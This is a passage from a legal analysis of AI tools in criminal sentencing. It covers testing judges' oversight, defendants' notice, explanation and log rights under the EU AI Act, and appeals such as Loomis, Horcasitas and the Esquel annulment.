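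The right minimum detection rate also depends on the task, since a reviewer can safely miss a spelling mistake but not a conviction. The number of uncaught errors depends on how many the tool makes as well as how many reviewers catch, so a court could set a limit on uncaught errors and work out the detection rate needed to meet it.

A court can suspend some of the system's functions and keep others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes retraining, stricter monitoring, and restricting or withdrawing approval in its list of measures for non-compliance. If judges catch wrong sentencing ranges but don't notice when a summary omits a factor, the court could switch off the summaries and keep the check of statutory limits. It should restore a suspended function only after the repaired version passes the test that the old one failed.

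### Testing judges without grading their sentences

Judges may object that a court administration could use test results to control them, just as it could use figures on how often they agree with the tool. Calling the tests "quality assurance" would not reduce that danger.

This design avoids part of the problem because it uses no live cases and does not score the length of a sentence. A judge who notices the burglar's father and still imposes 30 months gets the same mark as one who notices him and imposes 18. A confidential test on a mock file is also less intrusive than what appeal courts already do when they correct judges, publicly and by name, for applying the wrong statutory range. Few people regard those corrections as an attack on judicial independence.

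The choice of errors is harder to defend. Whoever counts it as an error to ignore caring responsibilities has taken a position on sentencing law, and a judge who disagrees would fail that item because of her legal view. Requiring the judges who set the test to agree on every item reduces this risk, but they could all share the same opinion. A judge taking the test should be able to challenge an item, and the court should remove it if the law is unsettled.

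How the court uses test results matters at least as much as how it obtains them. The EDPS warns against making overseers scapegoats and recommends examining the tools, procedures and pressures behind a failure. If judges miss five of six omitted facts late in the afternoon, the court should first ask why its schedule leaves them no time to read the file. It can answer this from group results, without knowing which judge missed which fact.

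Making the test voluntary would protect judges further, but the judges most confident in their checking might be the first to volunteer, and the court would then overestimate how well the others oversee the tool. A fairer solution is to require every judge who uses the tool to take the test, and to keep individual results as confidential as the oversight body's other figures on judges. A judge who does not want to take the test can sentence without the tool.

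## What the defendant must be told and can challenge

Tests on closed files measure how well judges oversee a tool in general, but a convicted person wants to know what happened in their own case. Suppose the burglar in the earlier example comes before a less careful judge, who imposes 30 months. The judgment reads smoothly but never mentions his disabled father, and his lawyer suspects that a tool wrote it.

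If the judgment also counts the spent theft against him, he can appeal on that error alone, without proving anything about AI. The tool matters most when the written reasons look sound, because he then has to argue that the judge never properly examined his case, and to do that he needs to know what the tool showed her.

### Notice that a tool assisted the decision

Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, a deployer must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. The text on the European Commission's website does not specify when the notice must come or what else it must contain. A line in the summons such as "this court uses AI" might be enough on a literal reading, but the burglar would not learn from it whether the judge had used the tool in his case. Notice before the hearing would help him far more, because his lawyer could check which documents the clerk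 had uploaded and point the judge to page 74.

For systems used for law enforcement, Article 13 of the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead. It requires authorities to make general information available, such as who processes the data, why, and how to complain. In specific cases they must add details such as the legal basis, but national law may let them delay or withhold these details, for instance to protect an investigation. Article 13 does not mention AI. Article 18 of the directive lets member states handle these rights under their own procedural law when the data are in a criminal case file.

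The Commission's draft guidelines count criminal courts as law enforcement authorities, which could leave defendants with the weaker form of notice about risk scores. The case for applying the ordinary notice rule is stronger for drafting tools, because the Act lists the administration of justice separately from law enforcement. In any case, the usual reason for secrecy, protecting investigations, hardly applies at sentencing, when the defendant has already been convicted. A court can avoid the dispute by notifying every defendant.

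Article 26(11) covers only high-risk tools, so it may not apply to a public chatbot whose provider has clearly excluded judicial use. The Act also does not make a sentence invalid if the court fails to give notice. The defendant can complain to the market surveillance authority, but only an appeal can change the sentence.

### An explanation of the tool's role

The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out a further right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A person has this right only if the deployer based the decision on output from an Annex III high-risk system. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, a condition that a prison sentence easily meets.

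The judgment should already contain the main elements of the decision, so the defendant mainly needs to be told what role the tool played. A useful explanation for the burglar would state that the tool suggested 30 months and drafted the reasons, that the judge saw the figure before forming her own view, and that she changed two sentences of the draft. Stating only that "the court used AI to support its decision" would explain almost nothing.

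The wording does not clearly cover cases where one body uses the tool and another decides. The Dutch probation organisations deploy OxRec, but the court passes the sentence, so the sentence is not literally a decision "taken by the deployer". A defendant could argue that the probation advice is itself a decision, much as the CJEU treated the credit score in the SCHUFA case. That argument is uncertain because the advice includes an officer's own assessment.

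Article 86 is also subject to exceptions in EU or national law, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc argues that its practical effect may be limited because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. This is less of a problem in criminal sentencing, which falls under the Law Enforcement Directive. The directive's right of access does not include the GDPR's express right to information about the logic of an automated decision, so Article 86 could give a convicted person a new right.

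It is unclear whether the right already applies. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the 2026 postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. Someone sentenced in autumn 2026 could rely on that date, but the court could reply that the rules defining high-risk systems have been postponed, so no tool yet counts as high-risk. The court's reading seems better, although it leaves Article 86 with no practical effect until December 2027.

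### Logs and how long they last

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records are meant to help identify risks and substantial modifications, and to help the provider and deployer monitor the system (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The article lists minimum contents, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification, so the provider of a sentencing tool has to work out what to record.

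The court must keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the tool's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 imposes a similar duty on the provider. Six months is too short for many appeals. In the Arizona Court of Appeals case *State v. Horcasitas* (2026), the defence filed its opening brief nine months after giving notice of appeal, according to the docket. A log kept for only six months would have been deleted by then. Since the period must suit the tool's purpose, a court should keep sentencing logs at least until the time for appeal has passed or, if the defendant appeals, until the appeal has ended.

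Neither article gives defendants a right to see the logs, so they have to rely on national rules about access to the case file and on their right to a fair trial. If the model runs on its maker's computers, the court may not control the logs unless its contract entitles it to copies.

### What an appeal court needs in the record

A log that complies with Article 12 may still be useless in an appeal. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that logging is a separate duty from enabling human oversight under Article 14. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs typically capture inputs, outputs, times, versions and errors, but not how the person used the output. It proposes recording the points at which someone exercised oversight and who owned the final decision. Recording who owned the decision would add little in court, because it would always be the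 judge.

For the burglary, an appeal court would need something like this:

| In the record | What the appeal court could check |
|---|---|
| The tool's version, settings and standing instructions | Whether a known fault could have affected the output |
| The documents uploaded | Whether the tool had the evidence about the father |
| The judge's provisional sentence and reasons, with the time | Whether she had her own view before she saw "30 months" |
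| The output as displayed, and when she opened it | What she read and how long she had to check it |
| Her changes to the draft and her note on the output | Which reasons came from the tool and whether she questioned them |

Suppose a judge recorded a provisional sentence of 18 months, the tool suggested 30, and she entered a final sentence of 30 months four minutes later with no note. That is good evidence that she deferred to the tool. If she moved from 18 to 24 months and cited page 31, that suggests she weighed the case herself. If she recorded no provisional sentence and agreed with the tool, she could have deferred to it or reached the same sentence on her own.

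Even a complete record cannot show what sentence the judge would have imposed without the tool. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly argues that a record lacking the necessary information cannot support a finding that effective oversight was possible, while a good record is only evidence of it. An appeal court therefore has to decide who should bear the consequences of an incomplete record. It seems fairer to place them on the court that chose the tool and controlled the record than on a defendant who could do neither.

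### *State v. Loomis* and its warnings

The best-known appeal over a risk score had no such record. In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when refusing probation and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

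Loomis claimed that this violated due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure. He could not test whether the score was accurate because COMPAS's maker treated the formula as a trade secret. He also argued that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool improperly factored in his sex.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence in 2016. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information entered about him, which came largely from public records and his own answers. The score was also one of several considerations, and the trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without it. The court accepted that including the defendant's sex made the predictions more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on sex in sentencing.

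The reasoning about accuracy is weak because a Dutch defendant could have confirmed every fact entered into OxRec without discovering that the software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners. The trial judge's assurance, even if sincere, is not much stronger, because people cannot reliably tell how much a number has influenced them. A provisional sentence written before the judge saw the scores would have been better evidence.

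For future cases, the court required reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges that:

- the company had invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies had asked whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
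- its makers had designed it for decisions by the prison and probation authorities, not for sentencing.

Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested these warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021). They showed 50 past cases to 878 Americans who had served on juries. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Plainer language and information about the tool's low accuracy made essentially no difference. When the researchers added strong graphic warnings, feedback and payment for correct answers, participants followed the tool's advice less, but mainly where it was closer to the truth.

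The participants were laypeople deciding on bail, so judges might respond differently, but the result is consistent with the anchoring experiments. General warnings probably do more to help a lawyer on appeal than to change the sentence. A specific notice, such as "this tool often misses payments shown in scanned statements", gives the judge something to check and might work better, though the experiment did not test one.

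### *State v. Horcasitas*

On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals took a much stricter view of disclosure. A jury had convicted Gabriel Horcasitas of manslaughter for fatally shooting Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in 2021. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played an AI-generated video in which his likeness forgave his killer. The family had made the video and offered it as a victim impact statement. The case concerns unreliable material placed before a court rather than human oversight of a high-risk system, because the judge was not using an AI tool.

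Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Judge Todd Lang said "I loved that AI", called the forgiveness genuine and imposed the maximum sentence of 10.5 years. The prosecution had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. The defendant, Horcasitas, had not objected at the hearing, so the appeal court could intervene only for fundamental error, a demanding standard. The court upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence.

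At the start of the family's video, the figure explained that it was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI. Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that the State and the family argued on appeal that the video was clearly credited to Pelkey's sister. The State added that she had been close to her brother and believed he would have said what the figure said.

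The court answered that "no disclaimer could cure that error", because the video presented words that Pelkey's sister had imagined as if they were his own. The figure even called itself a true representation of him. The disclosure made clear that software had generated the pictures and the voice, but the statements were still not Pelkey's. The technology lawyer Brown (2026) notes in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* that the court had no objection to the real footage in the video.

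Wales has said she is prepared to read the same script aloud at the new hearing (Gault, 2026, *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*). The judge would then hear it as a sister's belief about her brother and could weigh it as such.

The finding of prejudice is easier to criticise, because the video may not have lengthened the sentence. The figure in it forgave Horcasitas, and Lang remarked that he had not heard it request the maximum. But a lifelike victim can make the loss feel greater even while forgiving the killer, and Lang imposed a longer sentence than the prosecution requested. The court accepted that the record did not show precisely how the video had affected the sentence, but found it enough that "there is no question it played a role" and that this made the sentencing fundamentally unfair.

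### From an AI video to AI advice

The ruling does not bind courts in Europe or in other American states, but parts of its reasoning are relevant to AI advice. The closest parallel is a summary that attributes to a witness something she never said. If a tool writes that the householder "still cannot sleep", and her statement contains nothing of the kind, labelling the claim "AI-generated" does not make it evidence.

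The reasoning applies less well to a risk score, which is an estimate and does not attribute invented statements to anyone. The two rulings are compatible because warnings can in principle help a judge give imperfect evidence less weight, as the Wisconsin court wanted, but cannot make an invented statement genuine.

Draft reasons are harder to classify. They present the tool's reasoning in the judge's voice, and the burglar could complain that this hides whether the judge or the tool did the weighing. However, a judge can read a draft, agree with it and make its reasons her own, as she might with a clerk's draft. Pelkey was dead and could not adopt the script his sister wrote for him. The comparison with *Horcasitas* therefore works only if the judge never really adopted the draft, which again must be determined from the record.

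The approach to prejudice would help defendants more. If an appeal court asked only whether faulty output had played a role, the burglar would not have to prove how many months it had added. The burglar would still have to show that it had played a role, though, and few judges will praise a tool's suggestion in open court, as Lang praised the video.

If an appeal court sets aside a sentence because of a tool's suggestion, a judge who has never seen the suggestion should pass the new sentence, since the first judge cannot forget the suggested number. Gault reports that Lang will resentence Horcasitas, although Lang has already seen the video.

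### Appeals over a judge's own use of AI

In October 2025, an appeal court in Esquel, Argentina, annulled a robbery conviction because the trial judge had apparently used a language model to write part of the judgment. The text still contained a line from the model offering a revised section ready to copy and paste. The appeal court could not tell which reasoning was the judge's and ordered a new trial before another judge.

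Colombia's Constitutional Court had reached a different result in 2024, in judgment T-323. In a non-criminal case about medical costs for an autistic child, a judge had consulted ChatGPT and quoted its answers in the ruling. The court found no violation of due process because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting the chatbot, but it called for transparency and for guidelines on such use. The judge in Esquel could not show that the decision had come first.

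No European appeal court appears to have overturned a criminal sentence because of a judge's own use of AI. A defendant could rely on *Borgers v. Belgium* (1991). In that case, a legal official recommended that Belgium's highest court dismiss the accused's appeal, then joined its private deliberations as an adviser. The accused had no chance to reply, and the European Court of Human Rights found the trial unfair. A judge who gets a recommendation of 30 months from a chatbot is also receiving advice in private. A court could answer that the official had openly taken a position against the accused, whereas a chatbot is more like a textbook or a clerk, whose help judges need not disclose. That answer is persuasive if the chatbot only helped with wording, but much less so if it evaluated the defendant's own case.

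### Secrets that stand in the way

A provider may refuse to explain its tool because competitors could copy it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a GDPR case about credit scoring, the CJEU held that a company cannot refuse an explanation just by claiming trade secrecy. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. The ruling does not directly govern sentencing, but a criminal court could use the same method. The defendant often does not need the formula, because an expert can test for bias by rerunning the defendant's file with only the nationality changed.

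Secrecy of deliberation protects judges from pressure, and German judges must maintain it even after they leave office. It may well cover a provisional sentence and the judge's notes. If defendants could read that the judge had first thought of 18 months, judges might write their notes for the appeal court instead of for themselves. But the tool's output comes from outside, much like an expert's report, so disclosing it does not reveal what the judge thought. A court could give the parties the output and the list of uploaded documents, and seal the provisional sentence. National law would have to settle whether an appeal judge may unseal it. If nobody may, neither the defendant nor a judge accused of deferring to the tool can use the best evidence of the judge's independence.

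Undisclosed use of a public chatbot is the hardest obstacle, because the court has no log and the defendant has no reason to ask for one. The AI use in Esquel came to light because the judge copied text carelessly, and a more careful judge would have left no trace. Software meant to detect AI-written text would be a poor basis for an appeal, since it can mistake formal human prose for a machine's. It would be better to require judges to state in each judgment whether they used AI and for what. In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a British tax tribunal judge voluntarily disclosed using AI to summarise documents and took responsibility for the decision, so such a statement need not be burdensome. A judge could still lie, but a defendant who later found proof of a false official statement would have much firmer grounds for reopening the case than if the judge had merely stayed silent.
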